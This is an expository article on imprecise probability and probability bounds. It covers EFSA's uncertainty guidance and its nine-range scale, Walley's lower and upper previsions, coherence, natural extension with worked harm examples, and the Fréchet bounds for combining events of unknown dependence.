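# Imprecise Probability and Probability Bounds: How "At Most 5%" Conclusions Are Derived, Combined and Used

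## What a bounded probability statement says

A bounded probability is a probability stated as a range, such as "at most 5%" or "between 1% and 20%". The usual alternative, a point probability, is a single number such as 3%. Risk assessors often prefer a range because their evidence may support an upper limit without giving them any reason to choose 2% over 4%. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which gives the European Union scientific advice on food risks, has written rules for making such statements that are unusually explicit about what the range means.

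*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "there is less than 10% probability that mean exposure exceeds 10 mg/kg" of body weight per day. The statement has four parts. The quantity is mean exposure. People eat different amounts of a substance, but the average over a particular population in a particular year has one true value, which nobody knows exactly. The threshold, 10 mg/kg, turns that quantity into a yes/no question: is the average above this level? The probability is the assessors' degree of belief that the answer is yes. "Less than 10%" is a bound on that probability, which could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

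The sentence contains two ranges that are easy to mix up, one of exposures (everything above 10 mg/kg) and one of probabilities (everything below 10%). An assessor can adjust either. Someone who can't defend "less than 10%" at a threshold of 10 mg/kg may be able to defend it at 20 mg/kg, since the average is less likely to exceed the higher threshold. But the assessor can't drop the probability altogether. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that a range such as "Exposure is between 5 and 20 mg/kg" has no defined meaning until someone attaches a probability to it. The assessors might be sure of the range, or they might give it even odds.

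The yes/no question must also have an answer. EFSA's test is whether some experiment or procedure, possible at least in principle, would settle it to everyone's satisfaction. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with betting in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the longer Opinion that accompanies the Guidance. People can bet on the final score of a match but not on whether it will be a "good game", because they would disagree afterwards about who had won the bet. "Less than 10% probability that the product is unsafe" fails the test unless "unsafe" is defined.

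### Uncertainty about the world and variation in it

"At most 5% of people suffer harm" and "there is at most 5% probability that anyone suffers harm" are different claims, and neither implies the other. In a population of one million, the first allows up to 50,000 people to be harmed, even with certainty. The second allows at most a one-in-twenty chance that anyone is harmed, but all one million could be affected if harm occurs. Both limit the expected number of victims to 50,000, but a regulator would want to know whether the danger is steady harm to a small share of people or a small chance of a disaster.

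The 5% in the first statement describes variability, the real differences between members of a population. Variability gives rise to aleatory uncertainty. Someone who draws one person at random from that million has at most a 5% chance of drawing a victim, however well they understand the population. The second 5% describes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In this case, the assessors don't know whether the substance is toxic to humans. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, though it sometimes increases it by revealing a problem that nobody had considered. Research can't change variability, but a policy might, for instance by lowering the exposure of the people who eat the most. Benford and colleagues give this as the practical reason for keeping the two apart, since epistemic uncertainty calls for research and variability calls for risk management.

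Variability and uncertainty are still related. If people vary a lot, a small sample gives a poor estimate of their average, so variability adds to uncertainty about the average. How to treat variability depends on the question. For example, how much more sensitive humans are than laboratory animals varies from one chemical to another. In an assessment of one chemical, that variation is part of the assessors' uncertainty about it, but if they assess many chemicals together, they should separate the variation from their uncertainty.

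A single sentence can state both a frequency and how certain a panel is about it. Hart and colleagues offer the model wording that a panel was "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep" would catch a virus. In a national flock of a million, that means 90% certainty that no more than 300 animals would be infected, and a 10% probability that more than 300 would be. They recommend frequencies for incidence and "% certain" for uncertainty because assessors who use percentages for both write phrases like "a 10% probability that 10% of people" exceed a safe dose.

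### EFSA's definitions and its scale

EFSA calls a bounded probability an *approximate probability*, which its glossary defines as "a range or bound for a probability". In the Guidance, a *probability bound* is an approximate probability that an uncertain quantity with one true value lies in a specified range or exceeds a specified value. The sentence about mean exposure is therefore a probability bound, and the "less than 10%" in it is an approximate probability. The term "bounded probability" also appears in the research literature, as in Raices Cruz, Troffaes and Sahlin, *A suggestion for the quantification of precise and bounded probability*. EFSA's definitions remain in use. The minutes of its *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026) report a preliminary evaluation that found the uncertainty guidance still valid.

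For assessors who find it hard to name a range unaided, EFSA recommends a scale with nine of them:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–90% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% |

Assessors may pick several neighbouring rows ("less than 10%" covers the top three), use a different range, or give a point probability if they have one. The numbers express the judgement, and a verbal term should never appear without them. The scale is for uncertainty only, so nobody should use "extremely unlikely (1–5%)" to report that 1–5% of people fall ill.

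EFSA adapted the scale from one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses, and one change was to replace one-sided ranges with two-sided ones. On the IPCC scale, "likely" means more than 66%, which includes everything up to certainty. When EFSA's experts used that scale to assess bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, they were sometimes confident that a probability was above 66% but below 90%. A one-sided range couldn't express that upper limit, so EFSA made each range stop where the next one starts.

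A one-sided bound implies a range, because every probability lies between 0% and 100%. "At most 5%" therefore means 0–5%, and the speaker needs no evidence for the lower limit. "Between 1% and 5%" also claims that the probability is at least 1%, which needs its own evidence. Often a decision doesn't depend on that extra claim. If a risk is acceptable at any probability up to 5%, for example, the upper bound is enough to decide. Anyone who holds that a probability is at most 1% also holds that it is at most 5%, so a listener who hears "at most 5%" has no grounds for treating 5%, or the midpoint of 2.5%, as the speaker's estimate.

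### Why 0–100% is inconclusive

When assessors feel very uncertain, EFSA tells them to start from the full range of 0–100% and rule out the ranges that are not credible given the evidence. Sometimes they can't rule out anything, and the bound stays at 0–100%, which theorists call vacuous. The Guidance requires assessors to report this result as "inconclusive", "cannot conclude" or "unknown".

A range of 0% to 100% is true of every event, including a coin toss and tomorrow's sunrise, and it would hold for mean exposure even if the panel had never met. Reporting it as a result would make an absence of findings look like a finding. Some readers would also take the midpoint and read the range as 50%. Someone whose probability is 50% thinks the two answers are equally likely and should accept either side of an even bet, but someone with a vacuous bound has no such opinion.

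The IPCC largely avoids this situation by advising its authors to quantify uncertainty only where they have robust evidence or high agreement. EFSA instead held that assessors can give a subjective probability for any well-defined question, however thin the evidence, so its scale needed an explicit entry for assessors who cannot rule out any probability.

Assessors can also report "inconclusive" when their probability bound is informative rather than vacuous. Hart and colleagues describe cases where the law requires an answer of "safe" or "not safe" and the assessors are too uncertain to give either. For example, a panel might put the probability of harm at 20–40% and still have to answer "cannot conclude".

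A conclusion that looks informative can also depend on a vacuous bound. In 2008 EFSA assessed melamine, an industrial chemical, in food. Its exposure estimates for one high-consumption scenario exceeded the tolerable daily intake, but it could not say whether that scenario might occur in Europe. The finding was therefore conditional on a scenario whose probability was anywhere from 0 to 100%. EFSA requires assessors to list every source of uncertainty they leave out of their numbers in this way, and forbids them to call any of these "minor" or "unlikely". An assessor who can call one "minor" has a range narrower than 0–100% in mind and should state it.

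### Three readings of a range

Suppose, then, that an assessor says "between 2% and 10%". What do the two ends refer to?

According to Benford and colleagues, EFSA takes a range to mean that the assessors judge their probability would fall inside it if they took longer to specify it precisely. The range is therefore a prediction about their own judgement. If they go over the same evidence for another week and arrive at 12%, outside the range, the original statement was wrong. If a new study moves them to 30%, the statement wasn't wrong, because it described only what they could say with the evidence they had. This interpretation suits a busy expert who could give a precise probability but doesn't need to. It suits less well an expert who has thought for months and still can't choose between 2% and 10%, because more time may not produce a precise probability. The longer Opinion partly accommodates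 this second expert by allowing a wider range where the evidence is weaker. It notes that traditional subjective Bayesians, who use only point probabilities, would object.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the lower and upper probability as prices for a bet, such as a contract that pays €100 if mean exposure turns out to exceed 10 mg/kg and nothing otherwise. As Benford and colleagues explain his idea, a person need not have one fair price for the contract. They may have a highest price at which they would buy and a higher, lowest price at which they would sell, and these give the lower and upper probability (the next section gives the formal theory). Our assessor would buy at up to €2, sell at €10 or more, and do neither in between. Saying "at most 10%" is a commitment to accept €10 now and owe €100 if the threshold is passed. It involves no commitment to buy, because a one-sided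 bound gives only a selling price. With a vacuous bound, the person would buy only for nothing and sell only for the full €100, so they could not lose money and could gain only through someone else's generosity. On this reading, the assessor has no single fair price hidden between €2 and €10, and thinking for longer need not produce one.

The third reading starts from a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that fit the assessor's judgements. Suppose the assessor accepts any normal (bell-shaped) distribution for mean exposure with a standard deviation of 2 mg/kg and a centre between 5 and 7 mg/kg. The probability of exceeding 10 mg/kg is about 0.6% with the centre at 5 and about 6.7% with the centre at 7, so the bounded probability is 0.6–6.7%. The speaker is committed to the choice of which distributions belong in the set. They must be able to defend leaving out a centre of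 8, for example, which would raise the probability to about 16% and break the ceiling of 10%. The same set also gives consistent answers to other questions, such as a probability of at most about 0.6% that the mean exceeds 12 mg/kg.

The Opinion points out that the calculations for combining ranges are the same under every reading, which is presumably why EFSA accepts more than one. The readings differ on what happens when someone asks the assessor for their "real" number. On EFSA's reading, this is a fair request for more work. On Walley's, the assessor has already given every price at which they are willing to trade. An assessor who holds a credal set would have to pick one member of it with no grounds for the choice.

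How a range is interpreted matters most where knowledge is poorest. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) doubt that probabilities can properly reflect what analysts know about rare events with catastrophic consequences, and they mention interval probabilities as one proposed alternative. A range can address that doubt only if it represents a gap between buying and selling prices for a bet, or a set of distributions, rather than a point probability that nobody has finished working out.

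### Two things a bounded probability is not

A 95% confidence interval also has two ends and a percentage, but the ends are values of the quantity being estimated and the percentage describes the method. Suppose a survey yields a 95% confidence interval for mean exposure of 6 to 9 mg/kg. If researchers repeated the survey many times, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true mean. Strictly, this assigns no probability to the one interval they have. Benford and colleagues think it is often reasonable to reinterpret the interval as "95% probability that the mean is between 6 and 9", provided that the assessors have no other significant information about the mean, that the interval contains no values they consider impossible or extremely unlikely, and that nothing else in the study, such as unreliable measurements or an unrepresentative sample, would lead them to a different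 probability. This reinterpretation is a judgement rather than a calculation. Once the assessors have made it, they can conclude that there is at most a 5% probability that the mean exceeds 9.

The confusion is worst when the quantity is itself a percentage. For example, "1% to 5%" might be a confidence interval for the share of people who fall ill or a bounded probability that the illness exists.

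A bound also differs from a second-order probability, which is a probability distribution over a probability. Instead of "somewhere from 0 to 10%", the assessor says that every value from 0 to 10% is equally likely. This is a much stronger claim. Averaging over the distribution gives exactly 5%, so the assessor has a point probability for the event, along with a 50% probability that the "true" figure is below 5%. Someone who said only "at most 10%" has agreed to neither. Similarly, a distribution spread evenly from 0 to 100% has an average of 50%, whereas a vacuous bound, which allows any value in that range, has no average.

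Second-order distributions make sense when the inner probability is a real-world frequency, such as the unknown bias of a coin. For a one-off question, it is less clear what the outer distribution describes. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, says that second-order probabilities in engineering risk assessment represent scientists' degrees of belief that a model is correct. Zanetti argues against using precise probabilities for this and proposes that scientists report their confidence in a *set* of probabilities. EFSA also objects to judging how probable it is that a model is correct. Because all models are simplifications, it says assessors should instead judge how far a model's output may be from the real quantity.

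There is also an old worry that every probability judgement is itself uncertain and so needs a further probability, and so on without end. In the Guidance by Benford and colleagues, EFSA advises that assessors who doubt their judgement should widen the range until it covers the doubt, and then stop.

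## Lower and upper previsions

Walley's buying and selling prices work for any uncertain quantity, such as a cost or a number of deaths, as well as for yes/no questions. An assessor can use the general theory he built from them to check whether several bounds are consistent with each other and to work out what they imply about quantities that nobody assessed directly.

### Gambles and their prices

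A *gamble* is a reward whose size depends on an uncertain outcome. Formally, it is a bounded function f that assigns a number to each possible outcome. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. He wins €10,000 if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Suppose Jack knows only that the urn has no black balls. He can safely pay up to €5,000 to play, because he will win at least that much. If he is cautious, he won't pay more, since every ball might be red. After drawing a ball but before seeing its colour, he could sell the unknown prize to another contestant. If he is cautious, he would ask for €10,000, since every ball might be green.

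Jack's highest acceptable buying price is his *lower prevision* for the gamble, written L(f), and his lowest acceptable selling price is his *upper prevision*, U(f). Strictly speaking, these prices are limits. Jack commits himself to buy at any price below L(f) and to sell at any price above U(f), but he may accept or refuse a trade at exactly L(f) or U(f). If he learned that the urn held five green balls, four red and one black, and that the draw was fair, both prices would move to the expected value of €7,000. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who defined subjective probability through betting, called such a single fair price a *prevision*.

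A bet on an event A is the gamble that pays 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its two prices, L(A) and U(A), are the lower and upper probability of A. The buying and selling prices are linked by a rule that theorists call conjugacy:

U(f) = −L(−f), and for an event, U(A) = 1 − L(not A).

Suppose someone pays €0.95 for a bet that returns €1 unless severe harm occurs. They gain €0.05 if there is no severe harm and lose €0.95 if there is. They would get the same results by selling, for €0.05, a bet that pays €1 if severe harm occurs. Anyone willing to make the first trade should therefore be willing to make the second, so "at most 5% probability of severe harm" is the same commitment as "at least 95% probability of no severe harm". Because each upper prevision follows from a lower one, theorists usually work with lower previsions alone.

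All of this assumes that a reward twice as large is worth twice as much. For money, this is roughly true only when the sums are small compared with what the person already owns, which is why Miranda has Jack arrive at the urn with €50,000 in earlier winnings. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) replaces this assumption with a more general rule for combining gambles, so the rewards can be ordinary money.

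### Avoiding sure loss

The theory needs only a few assumptions about which transactions a person accepts. As Miranda lists them, the person rejects any transaction that loses in every outcome. If they accept one transaction, they also accept any other that pays more in every outcome. And if they accept several transactions, they also accept any combination of them in positive amounts.

The minimum test for a set of prices is that nobody can combine them into a certain loss. In symbols, for every list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ that the person has priced (a gamble may appear more than once),

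max over outcomes of { [f₁ − L(f₁)] + … + [fₙ − L(fₙ)] } ≥ 0.

Each bracketed term is the profit from buying one gamble at its highest acceptable price, so the purchases together must at least break even in some outcome.

Suppose three expert panels assess the same product. The first concludes that the probability of no harm is at least 80%, the second that the probability of moderate harm is at least 15%, and the third that the probability of severe harm is at least 10%. Each bound might look reasonable by itself, but someone who held all three would pay €0.80, €0.15 and €0.10 for three bets of which exactly one will pay €1. They would spend €1.05 to get €1 back, losing €0.05 whatever happened. When assessors give a range for every outcome, a quick check is that the lower limits add up to no more than 1 and the upper limits to at least 1. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur,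 2026) includes this condition among the axioms for such ranges.

The fault is harder to spot when the gambles have several payoffs. In Miranda's example, Jack pays €5,000 for the original prize. The host then offers him a second prize that depends on the same ball: nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. Jack pays €5,500 for it. He has spent €10,500, but the two prizes together are worth €10,000 if the ball is green or red and €9,000 if it is black.

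### Coherence

Bounds can pass this test and still be inconsistent. Consider an assessor who gives these ranges:

| Outcome | Stated range |
|---|---|
| No harm | 60–90% |
| Moderate harm | 10–30% |
| Severe harm | 0–50% |

Nobody can force a sure loss on this assessor, because some distributions fit all three ranges (70%, 20% and 10%, for instance). But the 50% upper bound for severe harm is higher than the assessor's other bounds allow. The probability of no harm is at least 60% and that of moderate harm at least 10%, which leaves at most 30% for severe harm. The assessor would pay €0.60 for a bet on no harm and €0.10 for a bet on moderate harm. Buying both yields a profit of €0.30 unless severe harm occurs and a loss of €0.70 if it does, the same as selling a bet on severe harm for €0.30. The assessor is therefore already willing to sell that bet for €0.30, although the table gives €0.50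 as the lowest selling price.

Prices are *coherent* when this never happens, that is, when no combination of accepted purchases justifies paying more for a gamble than its stated lower prevision. The formal condition adds one term to the previous test. For all gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ that the person has priced and every whole number m ≥ 0,

max over outcomes of { [f₁ − L(f₁)] + … + [fₙ − L(fₙ)] − m[f₀ − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

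Setting m = 0 gives the test for sure loss, so coherent prices always avoid sure loss. Incurring a sure loss is more serious than incoherence alone, because the assessor's bounds are contradictory and at least one must be withdrawn. If the bounds avoid sure loss but are incoherent, at least one is wider than the others allow, and the assessor can correct it by calculation. In the table, replacing 50% with 30% is enough.

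If a person has prices for every gamble, coherence reduces to three rules:

- L(f) is at least the smallest payoff of f.
- L(λf) = λL(f) for any positive number λ.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The last rule has an inequality because gambles can hedge each other. Someone might pay at most €0.02 for a bet that pays €1 if severe harm occurs, and at most €0.95 for a bet that pays €1 if it doesn't. Together the two bets always pay €1, so the pair is worth €1, which is more than the €0.97 sum of the separate prices. If a person has a single fair price for every gamble, the inequality becomes an equality and the prices are ordinary expected values.

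Coherence is a weak requirement. The vacuous bound of 0–100% is coherent, and so is a bound of "at most 1%" that someone made up. Incoherence shows that a set of bounds contains a mistake, but an assessor still needs evidence to defend coherent bounds. Miranda notes that Walley himself argued that coherence might be too weak to describe rational judgement fully, and that further principles could supplement it.

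### The lower envelope theorem

Bounds can also come from a credal set. The lower prevision of a gamble is then its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set. Under the *lower envelope theorem*, which connects this method with betting, a lower prevision is coherent if and only if some non-empty set of probability distributions produces it in this way.

Applying it means finding every distribution under which each gamble's expected value is at least its stated buying price. If one exists, any package of purchases has an expected profit of zero or more under it, so the package can't lose in every outcome. If none exists, some package of purchases loses in every outcome. The three panels' bounds fail in this way because no distribution can give the outcomes probabilities that add up to 105%.

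If the collection isn't empty, the stated prices are coherent when each equals the smallest expected value in it. Suppose Jack revises his offers to €5,000 for the first prize and €4,000 for the second, and learns that the urn holds ten balls. Ten balls in three colours can be combined in 66 ways, and Miranda lists the twelve that fit Jack's prices. Across those twelve, the lowest expected value of the first prize is €5,000, which occurs when all ten balls are red. The lowest for the second is €4,000, which occurs with two green balls and eight red, so both prices are coherent.

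The theorem lets people who think in prices and people who think in sets of distributions use the same calculations. It doesn't show that one of the distributions is correct. Different sets can also give the same prices. For example, adding every mixture of the distributions in a set never changes its smallest or largest expected value. Theorists usually add all the mixtures (and any missing boundary points), and then each coherent lower prevision for all gambles corresponds to exactly one set.

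### Natural extension

An assessor who has given some bounds often wants to know what they imply about another quantity. The *natural extension* of the bounds is the widest range for that quantity that is coherent with them. Any narrower range would need a judgement the assessor hasn't made. When the number of outcomes is finite, each end of the range can be found by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints.

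Suppose that a product may cause no harm, moderate harm (a loss of 10) or severe harm (a loss of 100), and call the three probabilities n, m and s. The assessor is willing to state that the probability of any harm is at most 0.30 and that the probability of severe harm is at least 0.02. The task is to find the smallest and largest values of

expected loss = 10m + 100s,

subject to m + s ≤ 0.30, s ≥ 0.02, n + m + s = 1, and no probability below zero.

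The distributions that meet these conditions form a triangle whose corners are the first three rows below. A weighted sum always reaches its smallest and largest values at corners.

| No harm | Moderate | Severe | Expected loss | Corner of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 | both sets |
| 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 4.8 | both sets |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 30 | original set |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | set with s ≤ 0.05 |
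| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 7.5 | set with s ≤ 0.05 |

The expected loss therefore lies in [2, 30]. The upper end is so high because the assessment allows all the harm to be severe. If the assessor can also defend a probability of severe harm of at most 0.05, the last two rows replace that corner and the range narrows to [2, 7.5].

Prices give the same answer. Let H be a bet that pays 1 if there is any harm and S a bet that pays 1 if there is severe harm. Ten H bets and ninety S bets together pay 0, 10 or 100, exactly matching the loss. The assessor would sell H for 0.30 and S for 0.05, and so should be willing to insure the loss for 10 × 0.30 + 90 × 0.05 = 7.5. Without the separate limit on severe harm, the cheapest package that covers the loss is 100 H bets, which cost 30. The lower limit is 2, because 100 S bets never pay more than the loss and the assessor would buy them at 0.02 each.

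These packages also show which bound is more useful to tighten. Lowering the limit on severe harm by one percentage point reduces the highest expected loss by 0.9, compared with only 0.1 for the same change to the limit on any harm. The assessor should therefore tighten the limit on severe harm first, unless that would be far harder than tightening the other.

Natural extension also gives bounds on events. In the narrower set, the probability of moderate harm lies between 0 and 0.28, although the assessor never gave a range for it. If the original bounds are incoherent, natural extension corrects them. For instance, Jack offered €5,000 for the first prize and said he wouldn't sell the second for less than €6,000. But selling the second prize for €5,000 never leaves him worse off than buying the first for €5,000, so natural extension lowers his selling price to €5,000. If the bounds incur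 a sure loss, no distribution satisfies the constraints and natural extension gives no usable answer, so an assessor should check for sure loss first.

### What bounds on events leave out

A point probability for every event determines the expected value of every gamble, but lower and upper probabilities don't. Two credal sets can give the same bounds for every event but different bounds on a gamble's expected value.

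Suppose three experts assess the probabilities of no, moderate and severe harm from a product as (0.98, 0, 0.02), (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and (0.95, 0, 0.05). A panel adopts these distributions and all their mixtures as its credal set, for which the highest expected loss is 5. If the panel publishes only its ranges of 70–98% for no harm, 0–28% for moderate harm and 2–5% for severe harm, a reader who uses them will calculate a highest expected loss of 7.5, because the ranges also allow the distribution (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). That distribution combines the second expert's pessimism about moderate harm with the third's pessimism about severe harm, but it matches no expert's opinion and no mixture of their opinions. The published ranges are correct, but they make the panel look less certain than it was.

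Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives a similar example about a football match. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. These judgements imply a range of 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. Consider a gamble that pays 1 for a win and loses 1 for a draw. Its lower prevision under the judgements is 0, since a win is at least as probable as a draw. The ranges alone also allow probabilities of 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw, so they give a lower prevision of −1/6. This loss of information also affects updating. If we learn that the home team didn't lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the judgements but only 2/5 under the ranges.

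This is why the theory starts from gambles instead of events. "A win is at least as probable as a draw" means that the bet on a win minus the bet on a draw has a lower prevision of at least 0, which is a bound on a gamble but not on any event. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* translates other everyday judgements, such as "E is twice as probable as F", in the same way. In the harm example, an assessor who couldn't defend the 5% limit might still be able to defend the claim that moderate harm is at least ten times as likely as severe harm, which is the constraint m − 10s ≥ 0. Adding this to the original two bounds narrows the expected loss from [2, 30] to about [4, 5.5], a smaller range than the 5% limit gave.

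Several better-known models are special cases of lower previsions. A *belief function* assigns probability to sets of outcomes when the evidence can't distinguish between the outcomes in a set. In Quaeghebeur's example, a cheap blood test can't tell group A from group B, so if five of eight people test as "A or B", the share with group A could be anywhere from 0 to 5/8. A *possibility measure* is the upper probability from a belief function whose sets are nested. A *p-box* bounds only the probability that a quantity is at or below each value. These models are easier to specify and compute with, but Walley found that most of the coherent lower probabilities he met in applications were too general to be belief functions.

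### Smith, Williams and Walley

The idea of probabilities that aren't single numbers is old. In 1713 Jacob Bernoulli discussed probabilities that don't add up in the usual way, and in 1921 John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities can't be ranked against each other. The modern theory grew out of de Finetti's work in the 1930s. He asked a person to name one price for each gamble and then let an opponent decide whether the person would buy or sell at that price. He proved that the person is safe from a sure loss exactly when the prices follow the rules of probability.

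In 1961 the British statistician Cedric Smith dropped the requirement that the two prices be equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probability, he questioned the assumption that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. Peter Williams turned this into a full theory in 1975, with prices for gambles as well as events, conditional prices and a proof of the envelope theorem. His work remained a technical report until a journal published it in 2007. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, suggest that the academic climate contributed to the delay, since even de Finetti's less radical ideas were outside the mainstream. De Finetti read the report but, as Williams later recalled, found it too close to "formal logic".

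Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed these ideas into a theory of statistical inference and gave the field its usual name. For problems with finitely many cases, his notion of coherence for conditional prices agrees with Williams's. Wheeler explains that current textbooks start with the set of gambles that a person finds acceptable and derive the prices from it. Unlike prices alone, this set can record whether the person accepts a gamble at exactly the limiting price, which matters mainly for updating on events with probability zero.

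### Should a rational person have one fair price?

De Finetti never accepted the change, although he knew that real opinions are vague. In a 1931 essay he wrote that he replaced his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of an imaginary person who could grade beliefs exactly, much as a physicist treats a length as an exact number although no ruler measures it exactly. On this view, a range of prices shows only that someone hasn't finished thinking, or that an observer doesn't fully know their opinion.

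De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage made the point in 1962 with a triangle. If all we know is that its longest side is 5 cm and its shortest is 4 cm, its area could be anything from about 7.8 to 9.2 cm². (The lengths are added here for illustration.) The triangle still has one area, which we lack the information to calculate, and nobody would say it has a "lower area" and an "upper area". Similarly, they argued, a person has one probability, even if we can only say which range it is in.

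De Finetti and Savage also tried to show that having two prices costs money. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell their example in euros. A seller offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if an event A happens, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 at the same prices that each pay €100 if A doesn't happen. Someone who gives A a probability of 63% buys the 63 cheapest tickets on A and the 37 cheapest against it, and gains €3,581 if A happens and €981 if it doesn't. De Finetti and Savage assumed that someone with a lower probability of 53% and an upper probability of 73% would buy only the 53 cheapest tickets on A and the 27 cheapest against it. That person gains €3,491 if A happens and €891 if it doesn't, which is €90 less in either case.

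The example's weak point is its assumption that a person with two prices judges each ticket separately, which Vicig and Seidenfeld consider unacceptable. The twenty tickets the person passed up form ten pairs, such as the €54 ticket on A and the €37 ticket against it. Each pair costs €91 and pays €100 whether or not A happens. A coherent person must accept a guaranteed gain, so they should buy all ten pairs, which recovers the missing €90. The example therefore works against people who ignore combinations of bets, but ignoring them violates the theory of lower previsions.

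De Finetti also complained that ranges soon become too wide to be useful. He imagined a doctor who has an 80–95% probability of visiting a patient and, if he visits, a 25–40% probability of curing him. The probability of both is then 20–38%, which de Finetti thought told us little more than common sense would. Vicig and Seidenfeld concede that inferences from ranges can be very imprecise, though some models give much wider results than others. But if the evidence about the visit and the cure supports only these ranges, the width of the result is no reason to prefer a single figure such as 28%, which would look more informative only because it omitted the uncertainty.

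Walley disputes the claim that rationality demands a single price. Miranda explains that Walley's theory involves two kinds of rationality. Internal rationality is consistency among a person's own judgements, which coherence ensures. External rationality is consistency with the evidence, and Walley allows for imprecision here. For example, suppose a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, while almost nothing is known about a new chemical. A precise Bayesian might give a probability of 50% both to heads on the next toss and to the chemical being toxic, and would then have the same fair price for both bets. Walley's theory allows a narrow gap between the buying and selling prices for the coin and a wide one for the chemical. The Bayesian can correctly answer that the difference in evidence will show up later, since a few experiments could greatly change the opinion about the chemical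 but would hardly affect the one about the coin. However, this doesn't explain why a person who has to name prices today should name the same one for both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also credits Walley with stressing the difference between an unknown probability and an indeterminate one. The triangle is a good analogy for an unknown probability, but the philosopher Mark Kaplan's distinction between indifference and indecision better fits an indeterminate one. Suppose someone declines both to buy and to sell a €100 contract at €5. If they are indifferent because €5 is exactly their fair price, improving the price by ten cents would be enough to make them trade. If they are undecided, and would buy only at €2 or less and sell only at €10 or more, they would still decline. A single price can therefore describe only the indifferent person's attitude.

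People with two coherent prices are as safe from a sure loss as people with one, so the argument from sure loss doesn't settle the dispute. To insist on a single price, the Bayesian must also assume that a rational person can always compare any two options. Walley rejects this assumption, with the drawback that a person with coherent bounds may have to choose between options without having a preference.

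## Combining bounds on events when dependence is unknown

Assessors often have bounds on several events and need a bound on a combination of them. For example, one group of experts may know about contamination and another about diets, while the decision depends on whether both of their limits fail, or whether at least one does. The probability of the combination depends on how strongly the events tend to occur together, which is often unknown. Natural extension still gives a bound, because it finds the widest range of probabilities that fits the separate bounds. For two events, it reduces to a pair of short formulas.

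### Deriving the bounds

Let a be the probability of A and b the probability of B. There are four possible outcomes: both events happen, only A happens, only B happens, or neither does. If the probability of both is x, then the probability of only A is a − x, that of only B is b − x, and that of neither is 1 − a − b + x. None of the four can be negative, so x is at most a, at most b, at least 0 and at least a + b − 1:

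max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The probability of "A or B", which includes the case of both, is a + b − x. Putting in the largest and smallest values of x gives

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that these limits, called the Fréchet bounds, are the tightest possible without information about dependence. Every x between the limits gives four probabilities that add up to 1, so a and b alone cannot rule it out. The upper limit for "or", also called the union bound, holds for any number of events, so the probability that at least one happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that all of them happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities.

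*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the bounds with two discs inside a square of area 1. The discs' areas, 0.29 and 0.22, represent the probabilities of two events. Sliding the discs changes their overlap but not their areas. When the smaller disc is inside the larger, the overlap is 0.22 and together they cover 0.29. When the discs are apart, the overlap is 0 and they cover 0.51. Independence corresponds to a position in between, with an overlap of about 0.064.

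The formulas also work when a and b are ranges. Because none of the limits falls when a or b rises, the lower ends of the input ranges give the lower limits and the upper ends give the upper limits. If A has a probability of 60–70% and B one of 80–90%, the probability of both is 40–70% and that of at least one is 80–100%. If the assessor has only "at most" bounds, the lower ends are 0 and the results are also "at most" bounds.

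Dependence can come from gaps in knowledge as well as from physical links between quantities. The Guidance by Benford and colleagues calls two sources of uncertainty dependent when learning more about one would change the assessors' uncertainty about the other. For example, the amount of a chemical in a food may have no physical effect on how much of the food people eat, but if both estimates come from the same survey, a flaw in the survey would cast doubt on both.

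### EFSA's intake calculation

The Guidance applies the union bound to a model that multiplies concentration by daily consumption to get intake. The assessors judge that the concentration has less than a 10% probability of exceeding 10 mg/kg, and that consumption has less than a 5% probability of exceeding 0.2 kg/day. The intake therefore has less than a 15% probability of exceeding 2 mg/day.

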